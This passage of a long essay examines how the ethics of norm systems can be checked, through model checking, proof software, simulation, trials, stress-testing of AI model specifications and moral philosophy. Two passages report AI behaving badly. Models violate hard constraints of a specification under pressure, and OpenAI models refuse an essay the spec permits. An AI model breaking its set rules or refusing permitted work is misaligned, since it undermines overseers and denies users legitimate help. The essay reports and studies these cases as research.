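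Later work has concentrated on making the output easier to use. When Kolyakov and colleagues hid measures that had nothing to do with a fault, all four people in their test resolved faults faster. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain each conflict in plain English and suggest repairs. Two small groups each fixed all four faulty rules with its help. Without it, on a different rule set, each group fixed only two of four in the 25 minutes allowed. This result is encouraging, but two groups are weak evidence. The study also counted a conflict as resolved once the checker stopped reporting it, which can happen because a rule that protects someone was deleted.

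### Following the rules and having the right rules

A robot can have consistent rules and still break them, so engineers also check its design. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the care robot finished what it was doing before it dealt with an emergency. Their tool found a run in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot took three minutes to abandon the task and two more to call for help, but the rule allowed only four minutes in total.

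In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish checking whether a system applies its ethical rules correctly from testing whether the rules are right. They compare this to the distinction between verification and validation.

The first kind of check used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, despite their obvious shortcomings. Under these laws, a robot must not let a human come to harm, must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. In the test, a person walks towards a hazard and the robot has two or three ways to intervene. For each pair of options, the model checker tried every possible ranking under each law: the first option better, the second better, or the two equal. Three options and three laws give nine such comparisons, and so up to $3^9 = 19{,}683$ combinations. The checker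 confirmed, for instance, that the robot chose an option that broke the third law only when every other option broke the first or second. This shows that the robot's program follows Asimov's laws, but it doesn't show whether robots should follow them.

Dennis and Fisher test whether rules are right by using scenarios in which they have already decided what the system should do. In one, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its rules rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. A model checker went through the combinations in which four landing sites might be available and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if it couldn't use an empty field. Such a test can reveal rules that the designers would reject on reflection, but not a mistake in the judgement they test the rules against.

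Dennis and Fisher argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to read the rules and approve them. Their example is a smart home they had programmed with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad effects. Among other things, the good effects must outweigh the bad, and no bad effect may be the means to a good one. When the house was on fire at night, it didn't evacuate anybody. Having the lights on counted as −1, because it uses energy, and people's safety counted as +10. The total of 9 met the first condition, but people needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad effect was the means to a good one. In the simplified version that Dennis and Fisher print, doing nothing isn't permissible either, because it achieves no good.

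They think many people would have approved this description without noticing the problem. The team behind the original system couldn't agree on how to solve it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating energy use as a further effect of having the lights on, rather than as a step towards safety. That removes the obstacle, but it changes only the description of the house.

### Norms that survive disobedience

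A model checker can also test what happens when agents ignore the rules. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, treat a norm set as a set of constraints on agents' behaviour, intended to give the whole system some desirable property. They then consider three ways to describe how much disobedience the property can survive:

- which agents' compliance is necessary, and which agents' compliance is sufficient;
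- what proportion of the agents must comply;
- a logical formula that is true of exactly those patterns of compliance under which the property holds.

Suppose the clinic wants to prevent dangerous prescriptions. The pharmacist's check catches every error alone. The doctor checks for allergies and the nurse checks the dose, which together catch every error too. Let $P$, $D$ and $N$ mean that the pharmacist, doctor and nurse comply. Patients are safe when

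$$P \lor (D \land N).$$

The pharmacist's compliance is sufficient but not necessary, since the other two can manage without her. The norms therefore still work if any one of the three disobeys.

Now suppose the clinic reorganises the checks so that the formula becomes $P \land (D \lor N)$. Two people may still be enough, but only if the pharmacist is one of them. If the clinic specified only the proportion of people who must comply, it would have to require everyone to comply to guarantee safety. The formula is more informative because the manager can use it to see whose absence needs cover.

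None of these measures gives the probability of a failure. The norms still work if any one person is careless, but if all three people skip their checks when the clinic is busy, the norms will fail on the nights when patients most need them. The manager needs evidence about why people disobey, which the formula doesn't include.

The reason for a violation also matters, because the violation may be a sign that the norm is bad. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the monitoring of behaviour from the judgement of what kind of disobedience it was. Some violations would lead to a sanction and also be recorded as a reason for reform, while trolling would lead only to a sanction. A nurse who breaks a confidence to protect someone could then be in breach and still give the clinic a reason to amend its norm.

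### Checking a moral argument line by line

Proof software can also check arguments for the norms themselves. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all must accept a moral principle, which he called the principle of generic consistency. It is roughly an improved golden rule. In outline, his argument is:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I can't act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
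3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My only ground for this claim is that I act for purposes.
5. I must therefore accept that everyone who acts for purposes has the same right.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this works, and many doubt the third step, because needing something doesn't obviously give me a right to it.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) writes out Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. Higher-order logic allows general statements about properties and propositions as well as about things. It is expressive enough that users can define other logics inside it, including logics of obligation, and reason in them with existing software. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller needed this because Gewirth's argument mixes claims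 about what people do, what is possible and what they ought to do. A person lays out the main steps of the proof, and automated provers search for the steps in between.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents this work on Gewirth's argument as a case study for LogiKEy, a framework for building and testing normative theories on a computer. The work uses conditional obligations, as logicians do for Chisholm's example. The provers helped to find and fix some minor problems in the argument, which is useful because a human reader can miss a gap that would make an automated check fail. To get from "I need freedom" to "I have a right to freedom", somebody has to add a premise that connects the two, and critics can then attack that premise directly.

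The software doesn't assess the premises. Let $T(x)$ mean that $x$ is a serious threat and $W(x)$ that the doctor gives a warning about $x$. Isabelle will accept this inference:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(T(x) \rightarrow O\,W(x)\bigr), \quad T(c), \quad \text{therefore } O\,W(c).$$

It will also accept the same inference with $\neg W$ in place of $W$, which concludes that the doctor ought not to warn anyone. Both proofs are valid, but whether either first premise is true is a question for moral argument.

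Users must also check that their premises are consistent. In standard logics, contradictory premises imply every statement, so someone who assumed a contradiction by accident could validly prove both Gewirth's principle and its negation. Software can rule this out by finding a model in which all the premises hold.

### Searches that take too long

Checking a given norm set is often easier than finding a good one. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies laws that designers fix in advance so that many programs, such as those controlling mobile robots, can coexist. A useful law forbids enough to keep the robots from colliding but still lets them reach their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding such a law, given what the agents can do and what goals they might have, is in general NP-complete. Roughly, this means software can check a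 proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

Each extra restriction doubles the number of candidate laws, as with Hooker's codes. A computer that tested a million laws a second would need about 13 days to test them all with 40 restrictions, and more than 36,000 years with 60.

But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Good software skips most of the possibilities, and Shoham and Tennenholtz identified conditions under which the search becomes manageable. The difficulty of checking depends on the question, and partly on whether the user spells out the norm sets or only names them. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) found in *On the Logic of Normative Systems* that model checking under norms ranges from P-complete, where the time grows moderately with the size of the problem, to ExpTime-hard, where in the worst case it grows exponentially.

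*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how tractable moral problems are for both human minds and machines. With or without a computer, finding the best plan for ten decisions with three options each means comparing $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ plans, before considering what anyone else might do. Following a rule such as "Treat the most urgent first" avoids that search, though it may not give the best result.

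Some questions have no general method for answering them, however long the computer runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program $H$ always answered this correctly. One could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$ itself, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". $H$'s answer about $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no such $H$ can exist.

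In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use this to construct a variant of the trolley problem, the dilemma where someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. Their robot has two choices, one clearly better than the other, but it provably can't work out which is better. A simple example would be a lever that is safe to pull only if some computer program eventually stops. No robot could choose correctly for every possible program.

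Englert and colleagues admit that their situation is artificial. Designers can also avoid the problem by restricting the system. A program with a fixed amount of memory can be in only finitely many states, say $n$. If it runs for $n$ steps without input and hasn't stopped, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. Running it for $n$ steps therefore shows whether it ever stops, though this may be slow, since fifty yes-or-no facts give about $10^{15}$ states. The aircraft with four landing sites is much simpler.

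A robot with little time can also treat an unfinished check as a failed one and ask a person to decide. This prevents some mistakes but causes many unnecessary interruptions, and it doesn't help when waiting is dangerous.

### What the symbols leave out

A solver would give the same results if someone replaced "harm" with "music" in every rule. The symbol stands for harm only because people have decided which events and measurements count as harm, and their decisions can leave out much of what the word means.

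The care robot was meant to respect its user's autonomy. Its designers used assent as a proxy for autonomy and detected assent by speech recognition. But respecting someone's autonomy also involves telling them what will happen, letting them change their mind and not pressing them. A confused user may say yes just to stop the robot asking. The measure "humanAssents" is then true, and a proof that the robot obeys its rules can be correct even though the robot hasn't respected the user's wishes. Before the repair, an unconscious person counted as having refused help under the same measure.

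Something similar happens with the aircraft. It could land in a field with overhead power lines and perhaps other aircraft on the ground, or on an empty public road. In the list of violations, landing at either site breaks only the norm against damaging property, so the ranking of norms can't distinguish between them. But landing in the field could also injure people, by cutting the power to a hospital or hitting an occupied aircraft.

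Designers can and often should add more symbols. But *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) warns that what is obviously reasonable to people in a situation is very difficult to turn into requirements. Calinescu and colleagues also point out that it is hard to know when a set of rules has enough exceptions. A sensor or a person must supply each new measure, and either can be wrong.

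Leaving the words vague also causes problems. Two nurses can agree to "avoid harm" while one thinks it includes letting a patient disconnect a monitor and the other doesn't. They may not discover the disagreement until a patient tries to do it. Writing the rule for a solver makes them settle the question earlier. If they record why they chose a particular measure, their colleagues can more easily tell when it no longer fits.

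## What can simulation, trials and public agreement show?

A solver can check every history its designers can describe, but it can't show how busy nurses will respond to a new rule or whether patients would accept it. For that, a clinic needs evidence about people. It can get this evidence by simulating its staff and patients, trying norms out in practice, testing the written norms on hard cases, or asking the people who will live under them.

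### Simulated staff

In an agent-based model, many simulated people each follow their own rules of behaviour, and their interactions produce the overall result. To compare norm sets, a researcher gives the agents aims and habits, runs the model many times under each norm set and scores the outcomes, as Montes and Sierra did with taxes. Their agents never responded to the norms, and deciding how agents should respond is usually the hardest part.

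Suppose the clinic's staff make 100 medication errors a month, and reporting an error promptly prevents harm half the time. Under norm set A, staff must report errors and nobody is punished. Set B adds a formal warning for whoever made the error. Staff then take more care and make only 80 errors, but they are also less willing to report them. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of errors that staff report, the numbers of harmful errors are

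$$H_A = 100 - 50\,r_A, \qquad H_B = 80 - 40\,r_B.$$

With full compliance, B is better because it results in 40 harmful errors, compared with 50 under A. If staff report 60 percent of errors under A and 20 percent under B, A is slightly better, with 70 harmful errors compared with 72 under B.

Researchers calibrate a model by adjusting it until it reproduces known facts, then check it against facts they held back. A clinic that already uses set A can audit its records and learn that $r_A$ is about 60 percent. It has no records of $r_B$, because it has never given anyone a warning. The model could therefore match all of the clinic's records and still be wrong about set B.

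In a sensitivity analysis, the clinic runs the model with every plausible value of $r_B$ and sees where the ranking changes. In this example, B is better only if staff still report more than 25 percent of errors. The simulation hasn't shown which set to adopt, but the clinic can now ask a neighbouring clinic that gives warnings whether its staff report more than that.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated players who could break a norm or punish those who did, with successful strategies spreading over time. He suggested that a norm might survive if people were also willing to punish anyone who failed to enforce it, which he called a metanorm. For example, suppose a nurse who reports a colleague's leak loses 3 points of goodwill, while one who keeps quiet loses 10 if others notice. A nurse then loses less goodwill on average by reporting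 only if others notice silence more than 30 percent of the time.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer, changing some parameters slightly or replacing some arbitrary assumptions. The players' strategies also sometimes change at random, or mutate. *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that without mutation, a population in which everyone follows the same strategy would stay that way forever, so the long-run result would depend on the starting point. The original runs alone were therefore much weaker evidence for recommending metanorms than they seemed, though none of this shows that metanorms fail among real people.

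Some recent simulations use language models as the agents and give them written norms, which the researchers call constitutions. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) scores each run by

$$S = \max(0,\ \alpha P + \beta V - \gamma C),$$

where $P$ is how much of a shared project the agents complete, $V$ is the share of agents who survive, $C$ is how often they act aggressively, and the Greek letters are weights. Because the score can't fall below zero, it can't distinguish a bad outcome from a worse one. If all the weights are 1, a society with $P = 0.1$, $V = 0.2$ and $C = 0.5$ scores 0, and so does one in which everyone dies fighting.

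The agents' behavior varies from run to run, so a comparison needs repeated runs. *Internal vs. External* (2026) uses ten runs to compare constitutions produced by deliberation with ones produced by an evolutionary search. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of $0.15\sqrt{2/10} \approx 0.07$, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be luck. The study also picks the evolved constitution with the highest average on the same ten runs that it uses for the comparison. This probably inflates that constitution's score a little, and testing it on fresh runs would avoid the bias.

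In one simulated world, the agents gather resources for team projects, and the best evolved constitution has seven rules. The first is to deposit any resource the team needs before doing anything else. The second is to keep total deposits well above those of the lowest teammate, because every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent with the lowest total. The second rule can help an individual agent survive, but it can't save everyone if the overseer always eliminates somebody. The search could change how agents respond to the overseer but couldn't remove the overseer.

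### Two rules in forty clinics

A trial replaces assumed behaviour with real behaviour. The clinic's two complaint rules, on anonymous complaints and immediate suspension, make a good example. A health authority could randomly assign 40 clinics to four groups of ten and measure, a year later, the percentage of patients who say staff treated them with respect. This is a two-by-two factorial design, because it covers every combination of the two rules. The results might be:

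| | No immediate suspension | Immediate suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Signed complaints only | 70 | 74 |
| Anonymous complaints allowed | 76 | 72 |

Allowing anonymous complaints raises the figure by 6 points without the suspension rule and lowers it by 2 points when that rule is in place. The interaction is the difference between those effects, −2 − 6 = −8. The average effect is (6 − 2)/2 = +2, which with two norms is also the Shapley value. Reporting only a trial's average effect would encourage clinics with immediate suspension to adopt a rule that makes their results worse.

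Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation among clinics under the same rules, and $n$ the number of clinics in each group. The standard errors are

$$\text{SE}(\text{average effect}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(\text{interaction}) = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 8 points and $n$ is 10, the interaction has a standard error of about 5, so an estimate of −8 could well be due to chance. With 160 clinics the standard error would be about 2.5, and the same estimate would be convincing. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many clinics, and detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect equally clearly takes sixteen times as many. Surveying more patients in each clinic helps less than one might expect, because patients at the same clinic share the same rules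 and manager.

The number of groups also doubles with each norm. Four norms need 16 groups and ten norms need 1,024, or 10,240 clinics at ten per group. Statisticians often save effort by testing only some of the combinations, but this requires assumptions about the rest. Take the three benefits from earlier, where a set scores 1 unless all three are in force, and suppose a government can afford to test only four of the eight combinations:

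- It might test no benefits and each of the three pairs. Every set scores 1, so the benefits look harmless.
- It might test each benefit alone and all three together. Sets that include the food benefit average 0.5 and those without it average 1, so the food benefit looks harmful. The other two look equally harmful, although each is fine alone and in any pair.

Neither half of the design reveals that the problem is the combination of all three.

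Some norms matter mainly in cases too rare for a trial. If staff at each clinic hear a serious threat once every five years, staff at 40 clinics would hear about eight in a year, or two per group, which is too few to compare policies on warning people. Other norms should not be assigned at random. It would be wrong, for example, for a health authority to stop requiring consent to surgery in half its clinics to see what happens. Even a perfect trial measures only the outcomes its designers chose, so it would miss a nurse's wrongful suspension under the complaint rules if they hadn't chosen to count such suspensions.

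### Written norms and hard cases

Testers can invent rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Language model developers have good reason to do this, because some publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for requests that bring the principles in such documents into conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in ordinary use, and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. They also added versions in which the user clearly leans toward one of the values. In one request, someone about to address a board wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. After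 removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests, and concentrated on about 300,000 varied ones.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured each of two values. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which is the result when half the answers are rated 2 and the other half 5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

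To see whether disagreement pointed to faults in the text, they asked three judge models whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, and took the majority verdict. All five answers were judged to break the spec on 1.1 percent of random requests, but on 5.1 percent of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Among those high-disagreement requests, the rate rose from 0.7 percent where disagreement was lowest to 9.7 percent where it was highest. If very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them.

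Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found contradictions and ambiguities. When someone asks for risky information that also has legitimate research uses, helping may break a safety principle, while refusing may break the principle of assuming good intentions. In response to a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both fell short of the required "objective point of view", which may not exist for such a question.

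The judges also interpreted the document differently. When a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted an answer because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omissions made it inaccurate. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, compared with about 52 percent if they had flagged answers at random at the same overall rate. If an answer fails whenever any judge objects, the share of answers that fail rises from 9.7 to 49.4 percent, so the apparent number of faults depends heavily on how one combines the verdicts.

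*Mind the Gap* (2026) accepts the conclusion that high disagreement between models strongly predicts faults in a specification. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) argues more cautiously that this signal can mislead in both directions. Models may disagree because they differ in training or ability, or were trained on an older version of the document. And if all the models resolve a contradiction the same way, the contradiction won't show up as disagreement. In a similar case from Zhang and colleagues' own results, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, even though, under the Model Spec, models should present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

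Models also break rules that they could follow. In tests reported in *BMMS* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o violated 41.5 percent of the Model Spec's hard constraints under pressure, and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7 percent. Two models with no connection to the Model Spec violated 22.0 and 23.2 percent of the same rules. No model could follow an impossible rule, so at least some of the OpenAI models' extra violations must come from the models rather than the text.

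Xie and colleagues therefore checked the Model Spec itself. They divided it into 405 rules, which form 81,810 pairs and almost 11 million triples. Since the rules in most pairs are unrelated, they grouped related rules with the same level of authority and had a language model search each group. The model could report an inconsistency only if it described a situation where both rules apply, showed that no response satisfies both, and explained why nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without those requirements, it reported 221 candidates, and the reviewers confirmed three. They rejected most of the others because an exception or example elsewhere in the document already resolved the conflict.

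In one confirmed case, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", to feed into another program. One rule forbids adding comments to such output, and another requires the model to point out false premises. In another case, a user who has put her child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery. A model could obey both rules by declining to reassure her, so they conflict only on von Wright's stricter view that it must also be possible to use each permission.

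The audit compared rules only in pairs and only within one level of authority. Nobody knows how many faults it missed, so the five it found are a minimum. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began discussing the cases internally.

Disagreement between models can still help locate unclear parts of a set of norms. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which models from different companies apply a written constitution to real conversations. When they disagree, software traces the disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a correction for a person to review. The procedure uses several companies' models because related models share biases and could agree even when the text is unclear.

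The fault may also be an omission from the document. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) notes that a list of principles doesn't determine a decision without a rule for combining them. If two minor principles favour one answer and a major one favours another, a majority vote among the principles and a strict ranking give opposite results. Neither result is a mistake if the document doesn't specify which method to use. A clinic could run a small version of the same test by giving five experienced nurses twenty awkward cases and asking each to apply the handbook alone. Where their answers differ, the clinic should ask for their reasons before concluding that the handbook is at fault.

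### Finding out what people value

All these tests need a standard, and one way to find one is to infer what people value from their choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used a survey in which 388 Swiss rail travellers each chose between two routes nine times. They assumed that saving time, saving money and comfort guided the choices, and searched for the weights on these three values that best matched the travellers' choices.

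A single set of weights for all travellers put almost all the weight on comfort and matched about 81 percent of choices. Dividing the travellers into three groups, each with its own weights, raised the match to about 85 percent. Roughly 262 travellers cared mainly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business travellers were overrepresented in the time group and shoppers in the cost group, which makes sense, and the program hadn't used this information to form the groups.

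However, the method doesn't discover what the values mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues decided that a route was more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. When a route was better on only one of these, they left the comparison to the program, and they suspect this is partly why comfort received nearly all the weight. A model that predicted travellers' choices without using the values matched about 96 percent of them, so the three values leave out something that mattered to travellers. The researchers also assume that everyone in a society understands its values in the same way, which they admit may not be true in multicultural societies.

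Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, drop that assumption. They used data from a public consultation held in 2020 by the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, where residents evaluated six energy policies and gave their reasons. From the answers of 876 people, earlier researchers had estimated how much each person cared about five values, including nature, cost and self-determination, and which values each person thought relevant to which policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues represented each resident by a software agent. Agents with similar views link up and move towards each other, and break off if their views are too far apart. The number of groups depends on how much difference they tolerate:

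| Tolerated difference, relative to all pairs of residents | Groups |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 45 |
| Half | 8 |
| Three quarters | 3 |
| The largest difference | 1 |

With eight groups, the policy of making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first in one group and last in another. Reporting a single consensus would have hidden this disagreement. But the residents didn't negotiate any of these agreements, and the researchers chose how much difference the agents would tolerate. The groups show which compromises might be worth proposing, but residents could still reject all of them.

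The formula for compromise also contains a moral choice. An agent that gives value $j$ a weight of $\omega_j$ loses

$$\sum_j \left(\frac{\omega^*_j - \omega_j}{1 - \omega_j}\right)^2$$

when its group settles on weights $\omega^*_j$. Suppose a nurse divides her weight 60–40 between safety and privacy, and a patient divides his 20–80. Splitting the difference would give 40–60. Minimising the total loss gives about 30–70, because the formula penalises moving away from a value that someone cares about strongly. That may be fair to people with strong convictions, but it also rewards anyone who exaggerates.

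Even complete agreement on values would not settle which norms are ethical. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two problems in testing the moral reasoning of language models. The value problem is to predict what judgements a population would make about a question. The norm problem is to reach a judgement about it by correctly applying a moral theory's principles to the relevant facts. A model could predict a survey perfectly without being able to justify any of the answers, or apply a theory correctly and reach conclusions that most people reject.

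The distinction between sharing values and accepting a norm also matters for consultations. Kierans and colleagues point out that everyone may care about harm, while a utilitarian adds up harms across people and a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total. Patients at the clinic might unanimously endorse privacy and safety but split evenly on whether a doctor should warn a neighbour when the warning would identify the patient. To find out whether patients accept its norm, the clinic has to ask about the norm itself, preferably using a case like this one.

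### Whether agreement makes a norm right

A norm may be wrong even if nearly everyone accepts it. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make this argument against Delphi, a language model trained on the moral judgements of crowd workers. They say such a model at best reproduces the opinions of the people who supplied the data. They add that the average judgement is no substitute for ethics, because people keep revising their norms by arguing and dissenting. Anyone who averaged people's judgements just before such a change would dismiss the reformers' views as noise.

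Patients' agreement to a norm may not show that it is ethical. They may accept it because they have never seen an alternative, or because the next clinic is two hours away. They may also agree to a norm that harms others. If everyone registered at the clinic votes to turn away emergency cases from the next town, the vote is unanimous only because the people it harms didn't take part.

Many philosophers nevertheless think that agreement does more than provide evidence. Rawls argued that principles of justice are those that free and equal people would choose in a fair initial situation, where nobody knows their own place in society. On this view, fair agreement is part of what makes the principles just. A more modest view is that agreement affects whether a norm is legitimate, meaning that the people who impose it have the right to do so. For example, if two ways of sharing out weekend shifts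 are about equally good, a fair vote gives staff a new reason to follow the winner. Staff can also reasonably resent a manager who imposes a good rota without consulting them, since they have to live by it.

These views are compatible with the objections if "fair" is defined strictly enough. The vote about the next town wasn't fair, because it left out people with a great deal at stake. Talat and colleagues object to replacing debate with an average, not to debate itself. But on the modest view, a fairly chosen norm can still be wrong. A properly run vote can give a manager authority to introduce a rule that turns out to treat someone badly, and the manager would then have a good reason to change it.

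The way a clinic consults people therefore matters as much as how many of them approve. If it surveys a thousand patients about telephone-only bookings, the deaf patient's objection may be only a tenth of a percent of the responses. At a meeting of ten people that included her and an interpreter, the others would hear her reasons and could look for an alternative.

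## Can anything show that the standard itself is right?

When the deaf patient explains her objection to telephone-only bookings, the others at the meeting need a standard for deciding how much it should count, and someone can ask what supports that standard. Suppose the clinic keeps confidences so that patients will trust their doctors, seek treatment sooner and be healthier. If someone asks why health should matter more than a person's freedom to neglect it, the clinic needs another reason, and then a reason for that one.

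Philosophers call this a regress of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes two ways to end it. Foundationalists think the chain can stop at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists think beliefs can support each other, as the answers in a crossword do, so no belief has to come first. Foundationalists have to explain why the chain may stop at one belief and not at a rival, and coherentists why beliefs that fit together are correct and not merely consistent.

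### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly say how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take his point to be that no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises alone. If no such conclusion follows, non-moral facts alone cannot show that the standard is right.

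Suppose a trial shows that more patients feel respected when they can complain anonymously. To conclude that the clinic ought to allow anonymous complaints, we also need a premise such as "The clinic ought to do what makes patients feel respected, unless there is a stronger reason not to." No trial or simulation, however well run, can supply this premise.

Logicians know of some odd exceptions. For example, "The clinic is open" entails that either the clinic is open or staff ought to lie. But this can't guide anyone, because to conclude that staff ought to lie we would also have to know that the clinic is closed, which contradicts the premise.

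Hume's point is narrower than people sometimes suppose. Facts still matter in moral arguments, since two people who share a moral premise may disagree only about what a rule will do. There may also be moral truths even if we can't deduce them from non-moral premises, just as rain falls even though we can't deduce anything useful about rainfall from premises that never mention rain. And being right might consist in some natural property, as being water consists in being H₂O, which nobody discovered by logic alone.

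*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, an article defending that method, concludes that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, and that we therefore have little choice but to appeal to human judgement.

### Four meanings of "shown"

How we could show that a norm is ethical depends on what moral claims are. One such claim is that staff ought to warn anyone a patient threatens.

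Moral realists think this claim is true or false whatever anyone believes about it. To show that it is true, we would need good evidence, as we would for a claim about a drug. The hardest question for realists is how our beliefs could come to match such facts. Evolution and upbringing might have given us the same moral beliefs even if the moral facts were different, so it would be a lucky coincidence if the two matched. Realists can reply that evolution also shaped our ability to count, and we don't doubt arithmetic for that reason. But miscounting lions would have endangered our ancestors, and it's harder to say how a mistake about moral facts would have.

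Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure, such as the fair choice Rawls imagined, would produce. On this view, we show that a norm is ethical by showing that the procedure would select it. The main objection is that if a suitable procedure has to be fair, then fairness needs support from somewhere else. If it doesn't have to be fair, it might approve anything, including the vote to turn away emergency cases from the next town.

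Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes, such as desires, rather than beliefs about facts. On this view, showing someone that a norm is ethical means giving them considerations that would lead them to share the attitude if they were consistent and well informed. According to Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, an early version called emotivism implied that the Allies and the Nazis fundamentally differed only in what they desired, so neither side could do more than persuade the other by non-rational means. After the war, many philosophers could not believe this. Simon Blackburn later developed a version of expressivism meant to explain why people may still call moral claims true. But if two people are consistent and well informed and still have opposite attitudes, it's hard to see what else an expressivist could show either of them.

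Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective requirements, and that there are none. On this view, nobody can show that any norm is ethical, though we can still show that a norm gives people what they want. The strongest reply is that we are more certain that torturing a child for fun is wrong than of any premise in the argument for error theory. That seems right to most of us, though people have been certain of things that turned out to be false.

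People who hold any of these four views can accept a verification of the clinic's norms. They disagree about validation.

### Deriving morality from agency

Smith thinks we can do better than appeal to judgement. In his argument, an agent is anyone who can find out what the world is like and act to get what they want. An ideal agent has both abilities to the greatest possible degree, and has them robustly, which means that she wouldn't lose them if things had gone slightly differently. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

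1. You have reason to do whatever your ideal counterpart would want you to do in your circumstances.
2. An ideal agent exists over time, so her earlier self could deceive her later self or spoil its plans. Her abilities are robust only if it isn't mere luck that she doesn't want to do this.
3. She must therefore want to have these abilities in future and not to interfere with their use.
4. Other people could also deceive or obstruct her, or fail to help her develop her abilities in the first place. Her abilities are robust only if she lives among people for whom it isn't mere luck that they help and don't interfere.
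5. Those people must be ideal agents too, and all ideal agents must want everyone to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
6. Everyone therefore has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else they want.

Smith calls these two reasons moral because they don't depend on what a person happens to want. People also have non-moral reasons to do whatever they like. The moral reasons protect anyone who can know things and act on desires, including infants and many animals.

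If the argument works, it supports some of the clinic's norms, since secretly selling a patient's records would probably count as interference. Hume's point doesn't refute it, because the first step already connects facts about ideal agents with reasons for action. But critics dispute that connection, among other things. David Enoch objects to theories of this kind on the grounds that someone could ask why they should care about being an agent, rather than something similar that doesn't have to meet the same standards. If they need a reason to care, the regress continues.

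The move from one person's needs to everyone's desires is also open to doubt. A tyrant with devoted servants seems safe from interference without wanting to leave anyone else alone. Smith can say that the servants' devotion is a matter of luck, and that only ideal agents would be reliable. But if the servants were devoted by nature and couldn't easily have been otherwise, the tyrant's abilities would seem robust enough, and Smith would need a further argument that the tyrant must want for the servants what they want for him. Smith introduces the desires in step 3 as the "most straightforward" explanation of an ideal agent's robustness, which leaves room for other explanations.

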